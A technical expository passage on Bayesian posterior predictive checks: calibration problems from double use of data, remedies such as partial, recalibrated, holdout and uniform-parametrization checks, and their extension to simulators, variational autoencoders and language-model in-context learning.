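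The probability of the observed data means little by itself. Even if the Poisson model were exactly right, a typical sequence of 50 daily counts would have a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁵. To judge whether such a probability is suspiciously small, the analyst has to compare it with something. One option is the probability of the same data under another model, but this requires having another model. A tail probability instead compares the observed data with other data sets that the same model could have produced. Gelman and Shalizi note that statisticians who disagree about how to calculate tail probabilities still agree that they matter because they make it possible to reject a model without having a specific alternative.

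The objection does identify a drawback, because the results of a check can depend on how the researchers collected the data, even when the posterior does not. If someone had recorded the café customer's orders until her third coffee, instead of for ten days, seven teas and three coffees would lead to the same posterior for θ. But the replicated data sets would vary in length, and the p-value for the number of teas could change. Gelman and Shalizi also warn that p-values can greatly overstate the evidence against a hypothesis.

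### Checking one model with another's data

A model that passes a check may have features that did not help it pass. To detect such features, Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, propose testing whether data simulated from one model would pass a check designed for another. They call this the posterior predictive null check.

Suppose an analyst has fitted models A and B to the same data, and both pass their own checks. She simulates many data sets from each model and computes the test quantity from A's check for each data set. This gives two distributions, which she can compare by eye or with a measure such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the distributions are nearly the same, data from B would pass A's check. The fact that A passed is then no evidence for the features that distinguish it from B.

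Moran and colleagues demonstrate this with points on a plane that come from three clusters. They fit models with one, two, three and four clusters and use a test quantity based on the likelihood. All four models pass their own checks, even the one-cluster model, because clusters can widen to cover the data when there are too few of them. Data simulated from the one-cluster and two-cluster models fail the three-cluster model's check, so the third cluster adds something the check can detect. Data simulated from the three-cluster model pass the four-cluster model's check, so the fourth cluster adds nothing that this check can detect, and an analyst who prefers simpler models would choose three clusters.

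When models A and B differ in kind, the analyst runs the comparison in both directions. If each model's simulated data pass the other's check, the models are equivalent on these test quantities, and she can keep both or choose the simpler one. If A's data pass B's check but B's data fail A's, Moran and colleagues recommend A. If both sets of data fail, each model captures something the other misses, and both are worth keeping.

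These results depend on the test quantity as much as an ordinary check does. Nearly all data sets simulated from the clinic's Poisson model would pass the negative binomial's check if the test quantity were the mean. They would fail if it were the variance-to-mean ratio, because that ratio is near 1 in the Poisson data and about 2.5 under the negative binomial.

### Why passing is weak evidence

Passing a check is stronger evidence for a model if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it had a high probability of detecting an error that was present. Gelman and Shalizi adopt this standard, and Mayo (2013) replies that they must show that their checks meet it.

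With 50 days of data from the clinic, a check on the variance-to-mean ratio at the 5% level has about a 99% chance of detecting the fault if the true variance is 2.5 times the mean. Passing would therefore be good evidence against such a large excess. If the true variance is only 1.2 times the mean, the chance falls to about 25%, so a model with this fault would usually pass. The check on the mean has almost no chance of detecting either fault.

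Real checks are rarely this easy to assess, because the analyst would have to know what errors to look for. Romero-Shaw and colleagues caution that a population model can pass their comparison of cumulative curves and still be badly wrong. For example, they cite an analysis of merging black holes and neutron stars that found evidence that some spin in the opposite direction to their orbit. Later studies showed that this finding depended on the population model.

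Gelman and Shalizi add that no model is safe from criticism even if it passes every possible check, especially if it contains latent variables. The clinic's daily rate is a latent variable in the model where it changes from day to day, but the model where families miss appointments together has no such variable. If both give the same negative binomial distribution for the daily totals, they will pass or fail the same checks on those totals, however many days the clinic records. But a manager who wants to reduce missed appointments might call families if they miss appointments together, or look for what goes wrong on bad days if the daily rate changes.

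## Using the same data to fit and to check

The clinic's mean passed its check because the analyst had fitted the Poisson rate to it. The same thing happens, less strongly, to many other test quantities. A posterior predictive check uses the same observations to fit the model and to judge the fit, and fitting pulls the replicated data towards those observations. The p-values therefore cluster around one half, so a 5% threshold flags a correct model less than 5% of the time and also misses more real faults.

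### One observation and two p-values

The effect is easiest to see with a single observation. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, uses this model:

y | θ ~ N(θ, 1), θ ~ N(0, 100²)

Before anyone sees the data, the model predicts that y is normal with mean 0 and variance 100² + 1, so its standard deviation is about 100. An observation of y = 500 would be five standard deviations from the mean, with a prior predictive p-value of 1 − Φ(5), or about 3 in 10 million, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

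The posterior check starts from the posterior for θ. Write w = 100²/(100² + 1), which is 0.9999. The posterior is normal with mean wy and variance w, so the posterior mean is 499.95. A replicated observation adds noise with a variance of 1, which gives

yʳᵉᵖ | y ~ N(wy, 1 + w)

The real observation lies (1 − w)y = 0.05 above the centre of this distribution, whose standard deviation is 1.41. The posterior predictive p-value is therefore Φ(−0.05/1.41) = Φ(−0.035), or about 0.49.

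The centre of the replicated data moves with y, so almost no observation can look surprising. For a p-value of 0.025, y would have to be about 28,000, some 280 standard deviations from the prior mean. If the model is correct, 95% of the p-values lie between 0.494 and 0.506, so a 5% threshold practically never gives a false alarm.

### How many alarms go missing

Two companion papers examined the problem in 2000. In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger worked out p-values for small samples in specific models. One example, taken from Meng, is a normal model with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ. The test quantity is the distance of the sample mean from zero.

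Suppose there are four observations, 9, 10, 10 and 11. Their mean is clearly not zero, but the model assumes a mean of zero and can fit such large values only with a large σ. The posterior therefore puts σ at around 10, and with that much noise a sample mean of 10 is not very surprising. With the usual noninformative prior, the posterior predictive p-value is 0.117. Moving the four observations further from zero barely lowers the p-value, because σ grows with them, and with four observations it can never fall below 0.116.

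Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) proved in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* that, for large samples and approximately normal test quantities, the posterior predictive p-value is calibrated if the test quantity's mean under the model does not depend on the parameters. If the mean does depend on them, the p-value is conservative, meaning it is small less often than it should be.

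Their theorem also gives the size of the effect. Let r² be the share of the test quantity's variance that the parameter estimates account for. If we convert a p-value to a z-score, a calibrated check on a correct model gives z-scores with a variance of 1. The posterior predictive check gives a variance of (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). The "plug-in" check, which fixes the parameters at their best estimates instead of averaging over the posterior, gives 1 − r². For a one-sided check with a 5% threshold, the false-alarm rates are:

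| r² | Posterior predictive check | Plug-in check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | below 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Averaging over the posterior makes the problem worse than fixing the parameters does, even though averaging is usually more careful. Fixing the parameters makes the simulated data vary too little, as in the café example, and this partly offsets the effect of using the data twice.

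The last row of the table applies to the clinic's average over the first 40 of 50 days, since those days supply four fifths of the data used to estimate the rate λ. The observed average of 3.5 was 1.18 standard deviations below its expected value, and about one replicated data set in eight would have an average that low. But when r² = 0.8, the z-scores of a correct model have a standard deviation of only 1/3, so the rescaled z-score is −3.5, with a p-value of 0.0002. This agrees with the earlier check on the 40-day average minus the overall mean.

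Using the same data to fit and to check weakens other checks much less. For the number of days with no missed appointments, r² is only about 0.07. For the variance-to-mean ratio it is practically zero, so the clinic's most useful check was already close to calibrated.

Low false-alarm rates can come with a reduced ability to detect real faults. Robins and colleagues found examples in which the posterior predictive test has a relative efficiency of 0.01 or less, which means it needs at least 100 times as much data as the best test to detect the same small fault.

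Letting the test quantity depend on the parameters does not avoid the problem. Robins and colleagues show that a discrepancy can give seriously conservative p-values even if its average is zero for every parameter value. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) gives a formula for the p-value when the discrepancy is the squared distance between the sample mean and θ in a normal model. As the sample grows or the prior flattens, this p-value tends to one half whatever the data are. With ten observations and standard deviations of 1 for both the data and the prior, it cannot exceed 0.515, so 0.5 is near the top of its range rather than a middling result.

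The theorem doesn't cover every test quantity. The largest gap between two cumulative curves, which the astronomers used to check their population model, is not approximately normal even in large samples. *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value under the modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2025) addresses a version of that case.

### What Gelman and Greenland want from a p-value

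Gelman does not think the normal example shows a fault, because he reads the p-value as a probability about replicated data. According to the fitted model, a new observation with the same θ has a 49% chance of exceeding 500. If the model were true, such probabilities would match how often the events occur, even if the p-values were not uniform.

He also points out that the inference is good. The posterior for θ is centred on 499.95 with a standard deviation of 1, which is about as precise as one observation allows. Changing the prior standard deviation from 100 to 50 or 5,000 barely affects this posterior, but it changes the prior predictive p-value to about 10⁻²³ or 0.46. He therefore sees no reason to check the posterior with a number that depends so strongly on the prior standard deviation.

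The epidemiologist Sander Greenland disagreed with Gelman in the emails that make up *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. If an observation fell five standard deviations from where he expected it, Greenland would suspect a recording error of orders of magnitude, or even fraud. He would not want to combine the data with the prior, however little weight the prior had. Gelman's posterior is fine only if the model for the data is right, and a conflict this large is a reason to doubt that model.

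Greenland also wants tests to have known error rates. A test with a 5% threshold should reject a correct model no more than 5% of the time and reject wrong models as often as possible. Robins and colleagues make a related point by comparing p-values to temperatures. Knowing that it is 30 degrees doesn't help you choose between swimming and skiing unless you know whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Similarly, you can't tell whether a p-value of 0.25 is surprising unless you know how p-values are distributed when the model is correct.

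Gelman replied that he has no use for a fixed rate of rejecting correct models, because he almost never has a correct model. Greenland proposed that analysts who report a posterior predictive p-value should always report a prior or recalibrated check as well. Gelman thought this was a good idea but would not make it a rule, partly because a prior check is impossible with a flat prior, and the exchange ended without agreement.

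I̶t̶ seems to me

 that each of them is right for a different purpose. Gelman's reading suits an analyst who wants to know whether the fitted model can reproduce a quantity well enough to predict it again. The model in the normal example can do that for the mean, so an alarm would be misleading. Greenland's demand is justified once a decision depends on the number, as when someone uses p-values to accept a model, rank several models or screen thousands of fits automatically. The clinic's 40-day average shows the danger, since its ordinary p-value was unremarkable even though the rate had clearly changed. A prior check also matters if the prior will be used again, for instance to predict a new clinic.

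Gelman himself gives an example where the recalibrated p-value is better. A researcher plans 1,000 observations but obtains only ten, and wants to test whether the full set is skewed. The posterior predictive check simulates the 990 missing values from the model, then compares the completed data with replicated data from the same model. Since 99% of the completed data come from the model, the p-value stays near one half even if the ten actual observations are clearly skewed. Gelman recommends avoiding test quantities that depend on unknown values unless the simulated part is very small.

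### Taking the test quantity out of the posterior

Bayarri and Berger proposed two p-values that avoid the double use. The partial posterior predictive p-value removes the test quantity's contribution before fitting. If T is the test quantity, the partial posterior is

p(θ | y without T) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(T | θ)

Dividing by p(T | θ) leaves only the information about θ in the rest of the data. The analyst then simulates values of T from the resulting predictive distribution and compares them with the observed value.

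If σ is estimated only from the scatter of the observations 9, 10, 10 and 11 around their mean, the estimate is about 0.8 instead of 10. With this smaller σ, a sample mean of 10 is very surprising, and the p-value drops from 0.117 to 0.00015. The ordinary t-test, which is exactly calibrated, gives the same p-value.

In the clinic example, the five days with no missed appointments pulled the estimated rate down. Removing their contribution raises the mean of λ from 4.0 to 4.4. Days with no missed appointments then become rarer in the simulated data, and the p-value for five or more of them falls from 0.004 to 0.001.

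The conditional predictive p-value serves the same purpose. The analyst estimates θ from the distribution of the data given T, then simulates T given that estimate, averaging over the remaining uncertainty about θ. In the example with four observations, the two methods agree exactly. Robins and colleagues proved that both are calibrated in large samples and, in some examples, as efficient as the best available test.

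Both methods require the probability of T for each θ. A binomial formula gives this for the number of days without a missed appointment, but there is no simple formula for the misfit of a brain image, and the analyst has to repeat the calculation for every new test quantity. Robins and colleagues therefore also suggest changing the test quantity so that an ordinary check becomes calibrated, much as subtracting the overall mean did for the 40-day average.

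### Recalibrating by simulation

Hjort and colleagues keep the ordinary posterior predictive p-value but work out its distribution. They draw θ from the prior, simulate a data set, fit the model to it and compute the p-value. They repeat this many times, and the recalibrated p-value is the share of simulated p-values no larger than the p-value from the real data. It is uniform by construction when the prior and the model are correct.

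Hjort and colleagues apply this reasoning to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. In a textbook, Gelman and others checked whether the middle of the distribution was asymmetric, obtained a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations, and concluded that sampling variation could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues get 0.208 with a million simulations. They object that neither number is reassuring until we know which p-values a correct model would produce.

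Recalibration works for any test quantity, but it is slow. If one fit takes ten minutes, a thousand fits take about a week on a single processor. It also requires a proper prior and is sensitive to which one is chosen. In the normal example, recalibration turns 0.49 back into 3 in 10 million. Hjort and colleagues accept this sensitivity because they regard the check as a test of the prior and the model together.

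Bayarri and Berger give a rough way to convert a calibrated p-value into odds. For p-values below about 0.37, −e × p × log p is a lower bound on the odds in favour of the model. A p-value of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.41, so the odds against the model are at most about 2.5 to 1. For a p-value of 0.001, they are at most about 53 to 1.

### Checking on data held out of the fit

A simpler remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and check it on the rest. In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) call this a holdout predictive check and say it is calibrated under standard conditions. They extend it to models that generate data from an estimated distribution of latent variables.

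A normal model with a standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior on the mean shows why checking against held-out data works. If the analyst fits the mean to n observations and holds out m others, the model predicts that the difference between the held-out mean and the fitted mean has a variance of 1/m + 1/n. If the model is correct, the difference does have that variance, so the p-value is uniform. If the analyst instead checks the model against the same n observations, the model predicts a variance of 2/n, but the actual difference is always zero.

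Splitting the data leaves less of it for fitting and less for checking. Suppose the clinic's analyst fits the Poisson model to 25 days and checks the variance-to-mean ratio on the other 25. If the true variance is 1.2 times the mean, the chance of detecting the fault falls from about 25% with all 50 days to about 17%. The split has no benefit here, because the check on this ratio was already calibrated without it.

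The choice of split also determines which faults the check can find. If the analyst fits the model to the first 40 days, which average 3.5, the p-value for an average of 6 over the last ten days is about 0.0004. If she splits the days at random, both parts contain a similar mix of early and late days, and the check will usually miss the change in the rate. Two analysts who split the same data at random can also get different p-values.

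Li and Huggins developed two kinds of split predictive check. The single version splits the data once, as above. The divided version separates the data into many blocks, runs a single split check within each block, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform.

The choice between a single check and the divided check matters when a fault changes how much the test quantity varies but not its average. Suppose the clinic's counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 10, and the test quantity is the mean. The difference between the means of the two parts then has 2.5 times the variance that the Poisson model predicts. A single one-sided check at the 5% level rejects the model only about 15% of the time, and a longer record doesn't help, because the actual and predicted variances shrink in proportion. But across many blocks, too many p-values fall near 0 and 1. A standard test for uniformity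 would probably fail to detect this with 50 blocks but would almost certainly detect it with 500, so the divided check is better suited to large data sets.

Population predictive checks compare the posterior predictive distribution with a new sample from the population. In practice, held-out data serve as that sample. This comparison is close to what most users want to know, but the held-out data must be independent of the data used to fit the model. Random splits of a time series, or of pupils within the same school, usually fail this condition.

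### Uniform parametrization checks

Covington and Miller's uniform parametrization checks use all the data for both fitting and checking, yet remain calibrated. They rest on an identity that follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a computer draws θ from the prior and simulates y from the model. It then discards θ and draws a replacement, θ̃, from the posterior given y. The joint distribution of the new pair is

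p(y) p(θ̃ | y) = p(θ̃) p(y | θ̃)

The right-hand side is the distribution of the original pair. If the model is correct, a single random draw from the posterior should therefore look like a draw from the prior, and the data should look as if that draw had generated them. This does not hold for the posterior mean, which varies less than the prior.

To test the model, the analyst converts every random quantity in it to a number between 0 and 1, called a u-value. The u-value is the probability, under the model, of a result no larger than the one that occurred. If the model is correct, the u-values of the parameters and the data are independent and uniform at any sample size.

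In the normal example, a posterior draw might be θ̃ = 499.3. Its u-value under the prior is Φ(4.993), or about 0.9999997, which is far too close to 1. The u-value of the observation is Φ(500 − 499.3), or 0.76, which is unremarkable. The check gives the warning that Greenland wanted. It also shows that the conflict is with the prior and that the observation agrees with the fitted θ, as Gelman argued.

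A first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), shows how u-values work for a time series. Each value depends on the previous one plus noise:

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + σεₜ, εₜ ~ N(0, 1)

After drawing φ̃ and σ̃ from the posterior, the analyst computes

uₜ = Φ((yₜ − φ̃yₜ₋₁)/σ̃)

If φ̃ = 0.6, σ̃ = 2 and the series goes from 5 to 1, the predicted value is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The observed value of 1 is one standard deviation below that, so its u-value is 0.16. Too many u-values near 0 and 1 suggest that the noise has heavy tails, while a correlation between neighbouring u-values suggests that one previous value is not enough to predict the next. The u-values of φ̃ and σ̃ test their priors.

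The random draw makes the check calibrated. Suppose the true φ is 0.6 and there are 200 observations. If the analyst computed residuals from the best-fitting φ, the correlation between neighbouring residuals would have a standard deviation of about 0.042, compared with 0.071 for independent noise, because fitting removes part of the correlation. A two-sided test at the 5% level that assumed 0.071 would then give false alarms only about 0.1% of the time. Using a posterior draw instead of the best-fitting value adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.057. Variances add, so the total standard deviation returns to 0.071.

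The check can still detect a fault. If each value actually depends on the previous two, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, the closest AR(1) model has a φ of about 0.71. The correlation between its neighbouring residuals is about −0.21, which is three standard deviations from zero.

Counts require an extra step because they are not continuous. In the clinic example, a Poisson model with a rate of 4 gives a day with no missed appointments a probability of 0.018. The analyst assigns each such day a random u-value between 0 and 0.018. About one of the 50 u-values should fall in this range, but five do.

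A different posterior draw gives different u-values, and hence a different p-value. Averaging the p-values over many draws would pull them towards one half and bring back the original problem. The Cauchy combination avoids this by transforming the p-values from K draws before averaging them:

C = (1/K) Σ tan(π(½ − pₖ)), p = ½ − arctan(C)/π

If a p-value is uniform, its transformed value has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that a few extreme values dominate the average. The average of several such values has the same Cauchy distribution whether they are independent or identical. P-values from different posterior draws are partly dependent, and their combined p-value is approximately right when it is small. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3 combine to 0.0037, while their ordinary average is 0.09. But a p-value very close to 1 can cancel one very close to 0,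 so the analyst should choose tests in which only small values indicate misfit.

The method requires a formula or an algorithm for the u-value of each random quantity, which is easy for an AR(1) model but can be hard for models whose distributions are available only through simulation. It also requires accurate posterior draws, and its exact guarantee assumes that the true parameters were drawn from the prior. An analyst who chose a very wide prior only for convenience should expect the parameters' u-values to reflect that choice, and may prefer to test the u-values of the data alone.

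## Checking simulators, deep generative models and language models

A posterior predictive check requires draws from the posterior and a way to simulate data from them. It doesn't require a formula for the likelihood, so it also works for models that scientists can run but whose likelihood they cannot write down. A neural network often supplies the posterior for such models, and a check may then fail because of an error in the network rather than in the model. Language models are even harder to check because they give predictions without a posterior to draw from.

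### Simulators without a likelihood

Many scientific models are programs that take parameter values and produce random data. To calculate the likelihood of a data set, an analyst would have to average over every path the program could have taken to produce it, and these paths may involve thousands of hidden random quantities. Simulation-based inference replaces this calculation with a neural network trained on the program's output.

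Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the method with a program that simulates throwing a ball. The parameter is the angle of the throw. The force is always the same, but a random tailwind and a measurement error affect the recorded distance. They draw 1,000 angles from the prior, run the program once for each, and train a network q on the resulting pairs of angles θ and distances x. Training minimises the average of

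−log q(θ | x)

so it favours networks that give high probability to the angle behind each distance. The trained network then returns an approximate posterior for any new distance almost at once.

For a recorded distance of 13 m, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both travel that far. If the longest possible throw without wind were 16 m, the two angles would be about 27 and 63 degrees. To check the result, the analyst draws angles from the network's posterior, simulates a throw for each, and sees whether 13 m is typical of the simulated distances.

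### A wrong simulator or a wrong posterior

Most tests of the network compare it only with the simulator. In a calibration test, for instance, the analyst draws angles from the prior, simulates a throw for each, and counts how often the network's 90% interval contains the angle that produced the throw. This test uses no real throws, so the network can pass even if the simulator uses the wrong value for gravity. The predictive check does use the real observation, so *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) counts it among the few diagnostics sensitive to a wrong simulator.

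They add that a failed check does not show whether the simulator or the inference is at fault, just as a sampler that stops too early can make a sound model look wrong. If someone throws a real ball 25 m but the simulated ball can't go much further than 16 m at any angle, the simulated throws will all fall short. Simulated throws will also fall short of a recorded 13 m throw if the simulator is right but a badly trained network estimates the angle at about 10 degrees.

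Other tests can help distinguish the two causes. Deistler and colleagues suggest comparing the observation with the training simulations before training any network. A distance of 25 m would lie outside the range of simulated distances, while 13 m would lie well inside it. With many measurements per observation, this comparison can miss a fault that affects only how the measurements vary together. A more thorough version fits a probability density to the simulated data and checks whether the density is exceptionally low at the real observation. If the observation looks ordinary but the network fails its calibration test, the network is the more likely cause.

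Both faults can occur together. Dax and colleagues warn that neural networks usually generalise poorly to data unlike their training data. A network that passed every test on simulated data may therefore return a nonsensical posterior for an observation that the simulator could never produce. Training the network on more runs of the same simulator would not fix this.

A posterior can also pass the check and be badly wrong. If the network puts all its probability on 27 degrees, the simulated throws land around 13 m and the posterior passes. The analyst would then report an exact angle and rule out 63 degrees, which explains the data equally well. Deistler and colleagues warn more generally that a posterior that has collapsed onto the maximum-likelihood estimate might pass perfectly. A calibration test would detect the collapse, because an interval with no width almost never contains the true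 angle.

Calibration tests also miss some faults. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes them, since 90% of the angles drawn from the prior fall in the prior's 90% interval. A predictive p-value could also miss this fault, because 13 m is an unremarkable distance for a throw at a random angle. Plotting simulations from the prior beside those from the posterior, as Deistler and colleagues recommend, would show that the data had not narrowed down the angle.

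The check can also lose power if the network infers only some of the simulator's inputs. Suppose all the throws in an experiment share an unknown error in the tape measure, but the network was trained to infer only the angle. The simulator then has to draw a new tape error from the prior for each replicated data set, so the replicated distances vary more than they should and a real misfit is harder to see. For this reason, Dax and colleagues note, predictive checks often require posterior draws of all the parameters.

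### Generators with latent variables

Deep generative models, such as those that produce images, usually give each observation its own latent variables. A variational autoencoder, for example, has an encoder network that turns an observation into a probability distribution over latent values z, and a decoder network that turns latent values into a simulated observation. Training uses a simple prior over the latent values, usually a standard normal distribution.

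After training, the latent values of real data often do not follow that prior. Their actual distribution is the aggregated posterior,

q(z) = ∫ p(z | x) p₀(x) dx

where p₀ is the distribution of the real data. When the two distributions differ, latent values drawn from the prior can give unrealistic results. Many systems therefore have a second stage, in which engineers estimate the aggregated posterior and generate new data from that instead. Image generators based on latent diffusion work this way.

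A check that drew latent values from the prior would test a procedure that these systems do not use. The aggregated posterior predictive check, which Dutta and Moran introduced in September 2026, tests the two-stage procedure. The analyst splits the data into a training set, an aggregation set and a held-out set, and then takes these steps:

1. Fit the model to the training set.
2. Estimate the aggregated posterior from the aggregation set. The simplest way to draw from it is to pick one of these observations at random and draw a latent value from its posterior.
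3. Draw latent values from this estimate and decode them, until the replicated data set is as large as the held-out set.
4. Compute the test quantity for the replicated data. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The analyst then computes the p-value as in other holdout checks, by comparing these values with the one from the held-out set.

### An experiment with a known answer

Dutta and Moran first tried the check on probabilistic principal component analysis, a model simple enough to solve exactly. It represents each observation as a weighted combination of a few latent variables plus noise:

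z ~ N(0, I), x | z ~ N(Wz, σ²I)

In their experiment, each observation had ten measurements and two latent variables. Each latent variable contributed a variance of 9 along its own direction in the data, and the noise variance was 0.1. They simulated 500 data sets, each with 5,000 observations for training, 5,000 for aggregation and 1,000 held out. The test quantity was the average of all the measurements.

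When the true latent values came from the standard normal prior, the p-values were approximately uniform, whether the replicated data used latent values from the prior or the aggregated posterior. Dutta and Moran also tried a method that gives each replicated observation the latent values of a particular real observation. Its p-values were far from uniform because it leaves out the variation between observations.

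For an average taken along one latent direction, this effect would make a one-sided test with a 5% threshold reject a correct model about 43% of the time. With the latent values nearly fixed, the average of 1,000 replicated observations has a variance of about 0.2/1,000. But the held-out observations have different latent values from the ones copied, so the gap between the two averages has a variance of about 18/1,000.

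In the second part of the experiment, they drew the latent values from two clusters, with 70% centred on (3, 3) and 30% on (−1, −1), but fitted the same model with its standard normal prior. Prior sampling now failed almost every time. The true average of each latent variable is 1.8, while the prior mean is zero, and with 1,000 held-out observations this difference is about 20 standard deviations. The p-values from the aggregated posterior were still approximately uniform.

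The wrong prior has little effect here because the noise is so weak that each observation nearly determines its latent values. Along the line through the two cluster centres, the prior shrinks the replicated average towards zero by less than 0.1%, or about 0.02 standard deviations of the held-out average. If the noise in that direction were as strong as the signal, the shrinkage would be about 50%, and the model would fail the check.

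Dutta and Moran prove that the check is calibrated for large samples if the errors from the model, the approximate posterior, the parameter estimates and the aggregation set are all small compared with the sampling error of the held-out average. This requires a held-out set much smaller than the other two. With 5,000 observations for aggregation and 1,000 held out, the aggregation error alone raises a 5% false-alarm rate to about 7%, too small a change to detect with 500 p-values. If the two sets were the same size, the rate would be about 12%.

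### Results with variational autoencoders

The results were less clear for variational autoencoders. Dutta and Moran trained them with a normal prior on four kinds of data: points from a heavy-tailed distribution, points from five heavy-tailed clusters, daily returns of two American stock indices, and images of handwritten digits. They chose a test quantity to suit each. For the stock returns, the quantity was the share of days on which both indices made an extreme move in the same direction.

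On the heavy-tailed points, sampling from the aggregated posterior produced heavy tails, but across 200 trials too many p-values fell near 0 and 1. The aggregation set was five times the size of the held-out set, so aggregation error alone would have caused only a slight excess. Most of the excess probably came from training or the approximate posterior. Autoencoders with more elaborate priors had similar p-values, so the added complexity gave no clear advantage on this test. A diffusion model trained directly on the data also had similar p-values.

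Resampling the latent values of real observations gave p-values consistent with a uniform distribution for the stock returns and the digits. Fitting a diffusion model to the latent values did worse on the stock returns, perhaps because it smoothed them too much. The good results warrant some caution because Dutta and Moran created their repeated trials by resampling the same data with replacement. Copies of an observation could therefore appear in both the training set and the held-out set, and a model that had memorised them could pass the check.

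A more basic limit is that a model passes the check regardless of what its latent variables mean if its decoder exactly reverses its encoder. Decoding the latent values of a real observation then returns that observation, so the replicated data are real data from the aggregation set.

### Prompts as data

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. A user might give the model several sentences from film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new sentence to label. The examples change the model's predictions without anyone refitting it.

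One explanation is that the model approximates Bayesian inference. On this view, training gives the model an implicit prior over tasks, the examples in the prompt are the data, and the answer is a draw from a posterior predictive distribution. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti supports this reading if the examples are exchangeable, which means that their order does not affect their joint probability. In a long enough sequence of exchangeable examples, there must be some latent variable f, with a prior, such that

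p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | f) ⋯ p(xₙ | f) p(f) df

Here f stands for the task and has the same role as θ in an ordinary model. But an ordinary posterior predictive check would need direct access to the prior or posterior of f, which a language model doesn't provide.

In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) replace each posterior draw with a long continuation of the prompt. The model generates examples one at a time, and each is added to the prompt before the next is generated. As the prompt grows, it fits fewer tasks, until it practically determines one. Another run can settle on a different task.

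The café customer from the first section shows why this works. After 7 teas in 10 days and with a flat prior, the probability of tea tomorrow is 8/12. If the model generates a tea, the probability for the next day becomes 9/13, and if it generates a coffee, 8/13. Over a very long run of simulated days, the probability settles on some value. Across many runs, the distribution of these values is exactly the posterior for θ.

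Short runs don't capture all of this uncertainty. The standard deviation across runs is only 0.088 after ten imagined days, but it rises to 0.127 after 200, close to the posterior's 0.131.

### The generative predictive p-value

The check that Jesson and colleagues built on this idea requires a prompt of n examples and some held-out examples of the same task. It has four steps:

1. Let the model extend the prompt with examples of its own, giving a long prompt L.
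2. Generate n further examples from L, each independently of the others. These are the replicated data.
3. Score the replicated and the held-out examples by g, the average of −log p over their tokens (the words and word fragments the model works with), given L.
4. Repeat many times.

The generative predictive p-value is

p = Pr[ g(replicated, L) ≥ g(held-out, L) ]

A small value means that the model assigns lower probability to the real examples than to the ones it generates. Jesson and colleagues prove that with infinitely long continuations the value equals the posterior predictive p-value on held-out data, if the Bayesian reading is correct and some technical conditions hold. They also test a version that takes less computation because it skips step 1 and uses the original prompt as L.

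The experiments tested whether a small p-value predicts that a model can't do a task. The language experiments used Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. It is much better than chance at judging film reviews and sorting news by topic, but barely better than chance at telling whether two medical questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts had 4 to 64 examples, and the continuations added ten more. At every threshold from 1% to 50%, the p-value was more accurate than guessing at separating the tasks the model could do from those it couldn't.

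Jesson and colleagues found similar results for smaller models that they trained from scratch. They trained one model to predict points on noisy curves and tested it on an unfamiliar kind of curve. They trained another to complete tiny images of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits and photographs. Across the experiments, the version with continuations detected more of the tasks that a model could not do, while the version that needed less computation raised fewer false alarms.

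The version with continuations can also show when a prompt has too few examples. On curves of a familiar kind, low p-values from this version went with larger prediction errors, but those from the version without continuations did not. With few examples, the model's predictions spread over many possible curves, so the real points look unsurprising. After a continuation, the predictions concentrate on one curve, often the wrong one, and the real points then look surprising.

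The language results are less conclusive than the others. They come from only four data sets, and each p-value used only 20 replicated data sets. The smallest p-value above zero was therefore 0.05, which makes the 1% and 5% thresholds the same test. Ten added examples are too few to approximate a posterior draw when the prompt already has 64. The score, as defined, also averages over every token of an example, although the label is only a word or so and the question is a sentence or two. The p-value may therefore depend more on how well the model predicts the text of the questions than on whether it can answer them.

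### Learning from imagined data

Updating a Bayesian model on data simulated from it leaves its predictions unchanged on average. In the café example, the probability of tea becomes 9/13 with probability 2/3 and 8/13 with probability 1/3, which averages to the original 2/3. This is called the martingale property, and the long continuations depend on it.

Suppose a language model tends to repeat itself, so its probability of tea rises from 0.67 to 0.75 after an imagined tea but falls only to 0.60 after an imagined coffee. One imagined day then raises the average forecast to 0.70 without any new evidence. After hundreds of imagined days, the model might settle on values that the real orders do not support.

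Jesson and colleagues assume that the model's predictions are exchangeable, or close to it, which would give the model this property. Training does not guarantee exchangeability. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, which could not happen if its predictions were exactly exchangeable. An analyst can measure the problem for a particular model and task by shuffling the examples in the prompt, and by comparing the current prediction with the average prediction after one imagined example. A large difference would mean that the p-value is no longer a posterior predictive p-value. It might still help identify tasks that the model can't do, since the experiments tested that use directly.

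Small violations can add up. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) studies methods that likewise replace the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation. In one example, the rule predicts a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the data so far, with a small bias added to each prediction. If the bias is constant, the simulated mean never settles, so there is no posterior. If the bias is 1/√t at step t, the mean settles on the wrong value. For n real observations with a standard deviation of 1, the total shift is about 2/√n, or two posterior standard deviations, so a 95% interval would contain the true mean only about half the time, however large n is.

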